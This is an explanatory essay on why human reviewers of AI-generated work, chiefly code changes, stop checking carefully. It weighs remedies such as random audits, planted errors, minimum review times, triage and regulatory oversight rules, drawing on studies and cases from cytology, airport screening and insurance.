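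Random audits are more dependable. Each month the shop could pick 200 changes at random and have a second person thoroughly examine the AI system's original versions, without knowing what the developer had decided. If 10 of the changes contain errors and the auditor catches 9, the estimated error rate is 4.5%, even if the developer has stopped reading the changes. The audit also gives an estimate of the developer's detection rate. If the developer had caught 3 of the auditor's 9 errors, that rate is about 33%, not the 80% they assumed. An estimate from so few errors is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 70%), so the shop would have to pool several months of audits.

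The changes to audit have to be chosen at random, because a developer asked to pass on doubtful ones will leave out the errors they don't suspect. The auditor's ability to detect errors also has to be independent of the developer's. If neither thinks to try entering the same discount code twice, for example, both will miss any error it would reveal, and the audit will underestimate the error rate and overestimate the share of errors the developer catches.

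### Better AI and weaker incentives

So far, the developer has responded to an AI system whose quality is given. A company that chooses or builds the system also has to anticipate how the developer will respond.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an organisation in which a person and an AI system both look for a good project. The AI system finds one with probability E, and the person can work to find one with probability e. If the AI system makes the final decision, the person's work matters only when the AI fails, so a better system gives the person less reason to work. In a simple version, where effort reduces the person's payoff by e²/2, they choose e = 1 − E. If the two sides also agree on which projects are good, the organisation gets a good project with probability E + (1 − E)². This probability is 100%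 with no AI, 75% with an AI system that succeeds half the time, 84% with one that succeeds 80% of the time, and 100% with a perfect one.

A mediocre AI system can therefore be worse than none, although this comparison ignores the burden on the person of working at full effort. Giving the person the final decision makes them work harder if they would dislike the AI system's choice. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may do best to limit the system's reliability, or even to use a system whose choices the person dislikes. However, their model is about searching for projects, which is somewhat different from reviewing output for errors.

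Dell'Acqua, whose recruiters did worse with better AI, has a model closer to review. A person can follow the AI system or make the effort to find the right answer for certain. Suppose that effort is equivalent to losing 0.2 of a correct answer, so the person checks only when they are less than 80% sure. If the AI system is 75% reliable on every case, they check everything and are always right. If it is 85% reliable, they follow it and are right 85% of the time. Their decisions are less accurate with the better system, but their payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The recruiters in the experiment knew that their AI system was about 75% or 85% accurate, and could earn a bonus of at most $20 for accuracy. Some of them may have made a similar calculation, although the experiment can't show that they did. Whether this is a problem for the firm depends on how much an extra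 correct decision is worth to it.

Researchers have since modeled how much a company would have to pay workers to stay attentive. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a "human-AI contracting paradox". According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises so steeply with reliability that a company may prefer to delay adopting AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a related effect in investment, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks.

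Suppose the shop pays the developer a bonus for every change that turns out to be correct. A $10 review that catches 80% of errors raises the chance of a correct result by 0.8p, so the bonus must be at least 10 / (0.8p) to make reviewing worthwhile for a developer who cares only about money. The table compares that bonus with the value of a review when an error would cost $50,000.

| Error rate | Loss prevented per review | Bonus needed for each correct change |
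|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4,000 | $125 |
| 2.5% | $1,000 | $500 |
| 0.1% | $40 | $12,500 |

In the last row, a review costs $10 and prevents $40 of losses, so the developer should do it. But the shop would have to pay $12,500 for nearly every change, because nearly every change is correct whether or not the developer reads it.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to motivate checking grows without limit as errors disappear. Cleverer payment rules may slow this growth but can't cap it. Random audits of ordinary output can correct the beliefs of a developer who wants to do the job well, but they give an indifferent one very little reason to start reading, since a developer who reads nothing will pass almost all of them.

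Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one the person corrects. If 5% of changes contain a planted error, a careful review catches 80% of them, and the developer receives $250 for each catch, then a careful review earns an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $250 = $10, whatever the natural error rate. To pay the same average for genuine errors alone, at an error rate of 0.1%, the bonus would have to be $12,500, and the developer would receive it about once in every 1,250 changes. Few people would work carefully for a bonus that rare, and some might be tempted to introduce an error themselves.

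In all these models, people work only for personal gain. A developer who cares about the shop's customers needs a smaller bonus, or none. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data with simulated workers who respond to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes, so the results don't show how real reviewers would respond.

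## What a required minimum review time can and cannot do

A company could stop developers from approving changes too soon, instead of paying them to read carefully. For example, it could lock the approve button until a change has been open for fifteen minutes. This would be cheap to introduce and seems an obvious response to approvals that take seconds, but whether it would improve review depends on why developers approve so quickly.

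A required minimum review time should help developers who want to review well but hurry because colleagues are waiting or their manager counts approvals. It may also help those who resolve each morning to read everything but start skipping by the afternoon, because skipping no longer lets them finish a review sooner.

A required minimum review time should do little for a developer whose mind has wandered to dinner. They will probably still be thinking about dinner when the timer runs out, and a longer review leaves more time for attention to drift. The effect on a developer who doesn't care about the shop depends on what else they can do while they wait. If they can answer email, they lose almost nothing by waiting, and reading the code takes as much effort as before. If they have to sit in front of the code with nothing else to do, they may read it out of boredom.

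The rule wastes time when a developer had good reason to check less. Suppose, as before, that an error costs the shop $500, that finding one takes five minutes of reading on average, and that a minute of review costs $1. If 1% of changes contain an error, a fifteen-minute review costs $15 and prevents $4.75 of losses. At an error rate of 5%, the best review time is about 8 minutes, and the other 7 cost about $3 more than they save. Fifteen minutes would be the best review time only if about one change in five contained an error.

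### Six hundred minutes a day

Two reviewers who each have five hours a day for review have 600 minutes between them. If 120 changes arrive each day, the reviewers can spend an average of 5 minutes on each. If every review has to last at least 15 minutes, they can cover at most 40 changes, which leaves 80 waiting or unreviewed.

If the 80 changes left over each day wait, 400 will be waiting after a five-day week. Reviewing all 120 daily changes for 15 minutes each would take 1,800 minutes a day, which would require six reviewers. The company could also accept only 40 changes a day, which might be sensible if people ask the AI system for changes mainly because asking is easy. But then much of any improvement would come from the limit on volume, not the minimum review time.

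Merging the 80 unreviewed changes would be worse than having no rule. By the search formula that Lijo borrows, reviewing every change for five minutes catches 63% of all errors. Reviewing only a third of them for fifteen minutes each catches 95% of the errors in that third, which is about 32% of the total.

The outcome also depends on which changes get the review time. Suppose 12 of the 120 changes affect payments and the other 108 affect only the shop's appearance, with the same error rates and losses per error as before (10% and $4,100 for payments, 1% and $100 for appearance). Without review, errors would cost about $5,030 a day.

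| How the reviewers spend 600 minutes | Losses prevented per day |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes on every change | $3,180 |
| 15 minutes on each of 40 changes, in order of arrival | $1,590 |
| 15 minutes on each payment change, and just under 4 on each of the others | $4,730 |

A minimum review time that applied only to payment changes would prevent about three times as much loss as one that applied to all changes. This estimate assumes that reviewers spend the required fifteen minutes looking for errors.

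### Experiments with enforced waiting

A fast response may be less suitable in a system that advises on parole than in a word processor. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that slowing an algorithm's response helped people judge its accuracy. People waited before they saw the algorithm's answer, so they had time to form their own. By contrast, a locked approve button makes people wait after they have seen the output, when they may already have made up their minds.

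Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, also tested a delay before the AI's suggestion appeared. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which the paper calls cognitive forcing functions. They either waited 30 seconds with a message that the AI was processing the image, had to click to see the suggestion, or made their own choice first and could then revise it.

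When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who used the forcing designs. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the forcing designs. People without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so even people who used the forcing designs would have done better on these questions by ignoring the AI.

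Overall accuracy hardly changed (56% and 57%), so if the forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, they must have hurt when it was right. The averages imply that when the AI's suggestion was correct, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Some of the improvement therefore came from people being more suspicious of the AI, which is useful only if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

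The experiment's average result also doesn't show how much the 30-second wait achieved by itself, because Buçinca and colleagues pooled it with two other designs and found no significant differences among the three.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%, though these people also liked and trusted the forcing designs less. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs mostly helped people who already liked to think. If so, a required wait would help least with reviewers who lack motivation. But the 13-point drop among the rest may still be real, and a larger study might have confirmed it.

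People may also take slowness as a sign of poor quality. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020) explains that people expect prediction to be hard for a person and easy for an algorithm, so they give a person credit for visible effort but not an algorithm. A delay that appears to come from the AI system could therefore make reviewers more suspicious without helping them find errors. A delay that the company openly imposes might not have this effect.

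*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gave people time after they had seen the AI's answer, which is closer to a minimum review time. Its 47 participants predicted whether students would pass a class from ten facts, such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more while seeing its predictions, in four blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. Nobody could move on before the time ran out. For eight students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

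Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time with either time limit, so the extra time didn't just make them disagree more with everything. But a quarter of those other predictions were also wrong, and people didn't challenge more of them when they had more time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that participants had no information about these students that the AI lacked. Extra time helps people use what they know, so a developer who can't read the programming language would gain little from it.

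The 10 seconds were also a deadline, so people who had 25 seconds may have done better because they no longer had to rush, not because they had to stay. Only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time available, while 24 said they did so occasionally and 8 rarely or never.

In a second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tried giving people more time where it was most likely to matter. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence in its prediction was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group had the same timing and also saw whether the confidence was low or high. The table compares these groups with people who always had 17.5 seconds and people who had 25 seconds but no AI.

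| Group | All students | Students for whom the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

More time by itself made almost no difference to how often people corrected the AI's low-confidence mistakes. Similarly, Shaw and Nave found that people followed a chatbot's wrong answers about as often with a time limit as without one. Also showing the AI's confidence did help, but no group saw the confidence without the changed timing, so the experiment can't separate the two. As a side effect, people who got the new timing without an explanation agreed with the AI's confident predictions slightly less often than the constant-time group (84% compared with 88%). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these people came to distrust the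 AI because they spent most of their time on its worst predictions.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier research. Enough friction can make people think, but too much can increase their mental load and worsen their performance. All of these delays lasted half a minute or less, and most participants were doing the task for the first time. A fifteen-minute lock is at least thirty times as long, and a developer who meets it forty times a week has many chances to find other things to do while waiting.

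### Limits on slides and on unbroken screening

Regulators already control the pace of some kinds of inspection, but two well-known rules limit workload or time worked without a break instead of setting a minimum time per item.

In US cytology laboratories, people examine cells under a microscope for signs of cancer, as in cervical screening. Federal regulations (eCFR) let one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which averages at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50. The limit applies to a person's total across all laboratories.

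This rule avoids the main weakness of a minimum time per item, because a screener can pass an easy slide in two minutes and spend fifteen on a strange one. It also makes clear that when there is too much work, the laboratory has to find another person or let the slides wait.

The 100 slides are a maximum, and the eCFR forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on re-examining at least 10% of the cases the screener called negative, and reconsider it at least every six months. If a screener missed one abnormal slide every working day, a random 10% check would include about a dozen of the misses over six months. The second examiner could miss some of them too, but the personal limit at least takes into account evidence about errors as well as time.

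The right limit is less certain. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), a set of draft standards for laboratories in New York State, would allow no more than 80 gynecologic slides a day, or six minutes each. The federal rule includes no estimate of how many missed abnormal slides its own limit prevents.

Better equipment has also changed the limits. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that the 100-slide cap came long before semi-automated screening devices. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such device in 2003, it set a maximum of 200 slides a day, which leaves an average of 2.4 minutes each. A competing device got a limit of 170 five years later. A company that required fifteen minutes for every code review would likewise have to reconsider the number whenever its review tools improved.

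Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport security staff who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then review none for at least 10 minutes. The EU has since amended the regulation, which remains in force.

This rule fits the research on the vigilance decrement fairly well. Much of the decline happens in the first 20 minutes, so the break comes too late to prevent it but lets the screener start again fresh. The rule does not reduce the misses that happen because targets are rare.

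A developer could follow the same pattern without reviewing any less. Five hours of review in 20-minute blocks with 10-minute gaps takes seven hours and twenty minutes, and the developer could write code in the gaps. It is doubtful that writing code would refresh them as much as rest, since the students in Helton and Russell's experiment who switched to another watching task got worse.

### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

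In some disputes, the review was too short for anyone to have done it properly. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system matched billing codes for routine, inexpensive procedures and that patients had already received the care. Some patients sued.

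At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have read most of the records. But the figure doesn't show that they were lazy. A doctor who signs denials in batches, in a system the employer designed for that purpose, may be doing what the employer wants. If a claim could be decided from the codes alone, reading the record would also have added little. The patients, who would suffer from any mistake, had no say in how much checking was enough.

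With a five-minute minimum, the same reviews would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for two months. The rule's effect would then depend on what happened to claims that nobody had time to review. If the insurer had to pay them, it would have a strong reason to flag fewer claims. If it could leave them waiting, the burden of the rule would fall on patients.

In 2024, California passed SB 1120, which bars insurers from letting an AI system deny care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified professional has to make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. Several other states have since passed similar laws. California's law specifies who decides and what they have to consider, but it sets no minimum review time. A patient could still use a 1.2-second review as evidence that nobody had considered their history.

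### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act also regulates human review without setting a time for it. Article 14, in the European Commission's text as amended up to July 2026, covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures in proportion to the risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

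Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of cases. Its most specific requirement is that when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

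Being able to overrule a system is different from examining its output. Someone with a working stop button and 200 cases an hour might have every power that Article 14 lists but no time to use them. The European Commission's *Article 26* partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that support includes enough time, but the article doesn't specify this.

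None of these requirements applied yet in late 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes them apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. Most systems in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030.

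In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth objects that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. This is fair about motivation and about how long people can keep paying attention, but too strong about skills, given Article 26. Hallsworth suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and keeping part of the working day free of oversight work, which would resemble the rules for cytologists and baggage screeners. Hallsworth also warns that some overseers have too much to check while others have too little to do, and that the remedies for these problems are almost opposite. A minimum review time would add to the load of overworked overseers and make those with too little to do more bored.

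### What a timer can prove

Review time appeals to regulators largely because it is easy to inspect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. But a very short review time is much better evidence of whether someone read the output than a long one. A developer who approves 600 lines after four seconds hasn't read them, while one who approves after fifteen minutes may have read every line or been doing something else. The GitHub reviewers' times from opening to review rose as their comments fell, but much of that time was probably spent waiting.

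Reviewers can also satisfy a timer without changing how they review. Suppose the two reviewers with 120 changes a day each keep three changes open at once. Every change stays open for fifteen minutes, so the log records 1,800 minutes of review and the company reports full compliance. The reviewers have still spent only 600 minutes, or five on each change. Software could stop the clock when a window is in the background, but it couldn't tell whether the reviewer was thinking about the code.

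A minimum may even shorten some reviews. A developer who would have spent twenty-five minutes on a difficult change may assume that fifteen is enough because the button unlocks then. The ban on using the cytology limit as a target addresses a similar risk, that people could treat a legal limit as the normal amount of work.

The company could still use the log to find impossibly fast approvals and have a second person check them. To find out whether longer reviews catch more errors, it would have to assign the minimum at random, say five minutes for some changes and fifteen for others, and have an auditor examine a sample from each group. Comparing long and short reviews without random assignment would be misleading, because developers probably spend longest on the changes where errors are hardest to find.

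## What tools and work design can do

A minimum review time only affects how long a proposed change stays open. Other tools affect which outputs a reviewer sees, how many errors those outputs contain, or how much work it takes to check them. Each tool suits some causes of poor review better than others, so how much it helps depends on whether the company has identified the cause correctly.

### Sending reviewers to the riskiest items

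When reviewers have too much to read, a company can direct them to the outputs most likely to be wrong. The largest test of this idea is MASAI, a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

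The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. They did 44.2% less reading, and false positives did not rise significantly. If workload means the number of readings, 1,000 women needed about 1,116 readings instead of 2,000, so roughly one woman in nine got a second reader.

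The extra cancers may not be due to the triage. Lund University, which helped fund the trial, notes that the AI system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. But the trial shows that radiologists could do a little over half the reading without finding fewer cancers, which is what matters for overload. HealthDay (2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. A higher rate with AI would have suggested that radiologists were missing cancers.

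A radiologist still looked at every low-risk mammogram, which protects against triage mistakes. The online shop's two reviewers spend fifteen minutes on each payment change and just under four on each of the others. Suppose the triage tool mislabels a payment change, with an expected loss of $410, as a change to the shop's appearance. The shorter review still prevents about $220 of that loss, compared with $390 for a full review. If the shop merged low-risk changes unread, it would bear the whole $410.

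### Smaller changes and automated first review

Smaller pull requests should also help with overload, since reviewers do better on small changes and comment on a smaller share of the files in large ones. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and a bad split can hide errors. The double discount comes from three files that each look correct on their own. If the AI system submitted them as three pull requests, a reviewer might never see them together. Splitting by purpose is safer, with all the code that determines the discount in one pull request and the new button in another.

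An automated reviewer can remove some errors before a person reviews the output. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. According to one source, CodeRabbit, an AI review tool, catches about 82% of planted bugs with a 15% false positive rate. According to others, automated reviewers catch style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy use.

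If the 82% figure is accurate and 1,000 changes contain 50 errors, the tool catches 41 and leaves 9, so fewer than 1% of the changes still contain an error. A developer who used to catch 60% of errors may catch only a third of the remaining ones, because they are rarer and probably harder to find. Even then, the tool and developer together would catch 44 errors, compared with the 30 that the developer caught alone.

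The 15% false positive rate could mean two things. If the tool wrongly flags 15% of the 950 good changes, it raises about 140 false alarms, but if 15% of its alarms are wrong, it raises only about 7. A company should find out which is meant before it buys the tool, because developers who have dismissed a hundred false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

The company that set out to double its output moved much of its review to AI. Anthropic's automated checker blocked far more dangerous commands than its testers did. Neither case shows how well a careful person reviews what such a tool lets through.

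### False threats in airport baggage

Unlike rest, planting errors makes them more common. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn at once whether it was planted. The system then removes the fake threat, and the screener inspects the bag again.

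In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another. False alarms didn't rise, but they were so rare throughout that students may have become somewhat more willing to report a target without a measurable increase in false alarms.

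The benefit depended on which targets the experimenters planted. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this happened because students looked first at letters resembling the planted target they had seen most often. A developer who keeps meeting planted discount errors might therefore get better at finding discount errors but not other errors. The experimenters also planted targets on a quarter of the screens, many times the share at airports.

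Planted errors also measure how well people review. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners with higher scores on planted images were more likely to pass the covert tests, so the scores reflect some real ability to detect prohibited items. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images.

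Part of the gap may come from fakes that are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to recognise such flaws will score higher without getting better at finding guns.

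Scoring one person fairly also takes a long time. Buser and colleagues found that distinguishing stronger screeners from weaker ones with the minimum reliability psychologists usually accept took about 100 planted images, and considerably more if the score was to have consequences for the screener. A developer who reviews forty changes a week, one in twenty of them planted, would need about a year to reach 100, so a software company would do better to measure a whole team.

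It would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors. Otherwise a developer who misses one that applies a discount twice will release it to customers.

### Estimating what reviewers missed

Suppose the shop plants 20 known errors and its reviewers catch 12, an estimated detection rate of 60%. Over the same period they catch 30 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, about 30 / 0.6 = 50 were present, and the reviewers missed about 20.

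This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers caught only 40% of the real errors, 75 were present and they missed 45. The airport results suggest that real errors will often be harder to find, and even a modest difference in detection can make the estimate of missed errors much too low. A team that catches 90% of planted errors and 30 real ones will estimate that it missed about 3. If it caught only 79% of the real errors, it missed about 8.

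The shop could make the planted errors more realistic by reusing real ones from its own past. But if it chose only errors that a reviewer had once missed, they would probably be harder to spot than average, and the estimate of missed errors would be too high. A mixture of errors that reviewers caught and errors that customers reported would be better.

Twenty planted errors are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 20 is about 36% to 81%, so the reviewers may have missed between 7 and 53 real errors, even if planted and real errors are equally hard to find.

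### Rotation and breaks

Field evidence that breaks remedy fading attention is weaker than laboratory experiments would suggest. For *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues randomly assigned airport screeners to work at the X-ray screen for up to 60 minutes at a time or for the usual 20. Over four months, the 60-minute group caught 85.5% of the planted threats and the 20-minute group caught 85.7%.

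The screeners in the first group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. The study is therefore better evidence for letting people choose when to stop than for hour-long shifts. Detection fell during a session only when screeners were viewing images quickly, and they also sped up as the session went on. For screeners who have to work that fast, a lighter load may help as much as a break.

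*Why stop after 20 minutes?* tested airport screeners in a 60-minute simulation and found that ten-minute breaks reduced distress but did not affect performance. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, radiologists mostly improved as they read more mammograms. One likely reason is that they could look at each image for as long as they needed, whereas a blip on a radar screen disappears. Developers also set their own pace, so a break every 20 minutes would probably do little for them. They may still need rest, because a developer may spend all afternoon on hard code, while the screeners spent about four seconds on an image.

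### Cheaper checks and news about misses

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when explanations made checking much easier. In code review, much of the work is finding out what the code is for. Agarwal and colleagues report complaints that AI-written code comes without reasons because no person decided why it should work that way. Reviewers therefore have to work out what the code was meant to do before they can judge it.

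A company could require each pull request to come with a short statement of its purpose and a page where the reviewer can try the change out. The reviewer could then test entering the same discount code twice in seconds. If this cut the cost of a review in the earlier example from $10 to $4, reviewing would be worth the cost at error rates above 1% instead of 2.5%. Developers would then have a reason to check changes with error rates between 1% and 2.5%, which they had been right to skip before.

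A fluent explanation could instead make reviewers less careful. Several developers in the opinion study say that polished code has this effect. A summary such as "handles all discount codes correctly" saves effort only for a reviewer who believes it. Tests that the AI system wrote have a similar weakness, since if the system never took duplicate codes into account, its tests won't cover them.

Planted targets helped even without feedback, but people may make more effort if they also find out what they missed. In the last letter-search experiment, students who got feedback on planted targets found 75.1% of the ordinary ones, compared with 68.0% for students without feedback. But the gap was about as large in the part of the session that had no planted targets. The benefit of feedback may have carried over to that part, or the students who got it may have been better searchers to begin with.

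Skipping reviews looks safe to developers who rarely hear about the errors they let through. Telling them about every error that the company later traces to their approvals would correct that belief, even if it didn't increase their motivation.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A person who has already seen the AI's answer may look for reasons to accept it. In judgement-first designs, people must record their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested one such design but pooled its results with those of their other forcing designs.

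In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI system's result. Mammograms that the AI system gave a high enough risk score went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist plus the AI system found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The study had no group of radiologists who saw the AI's result first, so it can't show whether hiding the result helped.

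The idea is harder to apply to code because the AI's answer is the thing under review. A developer could write down what a change must handle before opening it, and might then think of duplicate codes. The company could also hide an automated reviewer's comments until the developer has finished reviewing.

Comparing two separate reviews also gives an estimate of missed errors, as a random audit does. Suppose the developer finds 30 errors, the automated reviewer finds 40, and 24 are the same. The developer caught 24 of the 40 errors the automated reviewer found, or 60%. If the developer's 30 errors are also about 60% of the total, there were about 50 errors. Together they found 46 and missed about 4. Like an audit's estimate, this one is misleading if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The developer still has to do a full review, so this design doesn't save an overloaded reviewer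 any time.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI laboratories undergo comprehension audits, which test the people instead of the output. Independent auditors choose and study a piece of work, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Those people must explain what the work does, why they designed it as they did, and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

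Someone in the group must be able to explain each important part of the work, though no one person has to know everything. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field often can't. If the group can't give the required explanations, it must stop developing that work, and the laboratory must hold back any release that depends on it until the group can show that it understands the work. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its right to release anything. Failures are not supposed to count against individuals in their performance reviews, so the pressure comes from having the work halted.

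Bodkin and colleagues describe the underlying problem as volume, but audits don't give people more time. They are suited to people who could understand their work and would do so if the laboratory required it before they could continue. That is the situation when the cause is laziness, lack of discipline, or incentives that reward output alone. If there is more output than anyone can understand, audits can help only by stopping work until there is less of it.

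The effect of these audits is untested. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automation more, but in a later experiment, imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. They suggest a trial of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's. They acknowledge that if the trial found no gaps in the staff's understanding of their work, nobody could tell whether the staff understood it well or the audits were poor at finding gaps.

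### How automated review may weaken reviewers

Auditing other people's work or checking an automated reviewer requires skill at reviewing, and many developers worry that automated review will erode that skill. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 documents, used a language model to label passages in a sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how the claims were related.

In their account, human reviewers learn to spot subtle errors and come to understand how a program works by reading code closely. If an AI reviewer does the reading, they get less practice and know the program less well, which makes their next review harder and gives them more reason to leave it to the AI. Junior developers also lose the comments they used to learn from, and a team may end up with code that nobody feels responsible for. Even an attentive reviewer who looks only at the overall design may lose touch with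 the details.

These are opinions, some from companies with tools to sell, and the study doesn't measure whether anyone's skill declined. It also includes the opposite view, that AI assistance makes reviewers more capable by taking over routine checks. Bodkin and colleagues cite some experimental evidence for the worry: in randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults. But those developers were learning something new, so the experiments don't test whether experienced reviewers lose a skill they already have.

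A company could guard against the loss by having each developer review a few changes a week without AI help. It could also plant errors in some of those changes to check whether the team's detection rate was falling.

### Checking the checker

The main objection to automated review is that people will also stop checking the automated reviewer if it is reliable. A developer who skims an AI system's code because it is nearly always right will probably skim an automated reviewer's approvals for the same reason.

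People can check a random sample of approvals instead of all of them. Suppose an automated reviewer approves 1,000 changes a month and 5% of these approvals are wrong. The chance that a random sample of n approvals includes at least one wrong one is 1 − 0.95^n, so a sample of 45 gives a 90% chance. A developer who recognises only 80% of wrong approvals would have to check 57 to have the same chance of catching one. At twenty minutes each, that takes 19 hours a month, compared with 333 hours to check all 1,000 as thoroughly.

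The company can protect 19 hours for careful review more easily than 333. It can also make the sample less monotonous by adding 20 changes with known errors to the 57. That would raise the share of bad changes from 5% to about 30%, much closer to the conditions in which radiologists missed far fewer cancers.

But a sample only helps people judge how far to trust the automated reviewer. The 57 sampled approvals would include about 3 of the month's 50 errors, and the other 47 would go through. Sampling works even less well for rare disasters. If one approval in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect checker would need to review about 2,300 approvals to have a 90% chance of finding a wrong one. Where a single error could do enormous damage, a person still has to look at every change.

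People also won't necessarily check less over time. In public GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the share of merged AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. However, for 40% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who looked at the work was the one who had asked for it. If that counts as independent review, AI-written code seems to get more independent review than human-written code; if not, it seems to get less.

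### When the tool doesn't fit the cause

A tool can fail, or make things worse, when a company has misjudged why its reviewers miss errors.

| Tool | Actual cause | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Triage or a shorter queue | The reviewer doesn't care | They finish earlier and read no more carefully |
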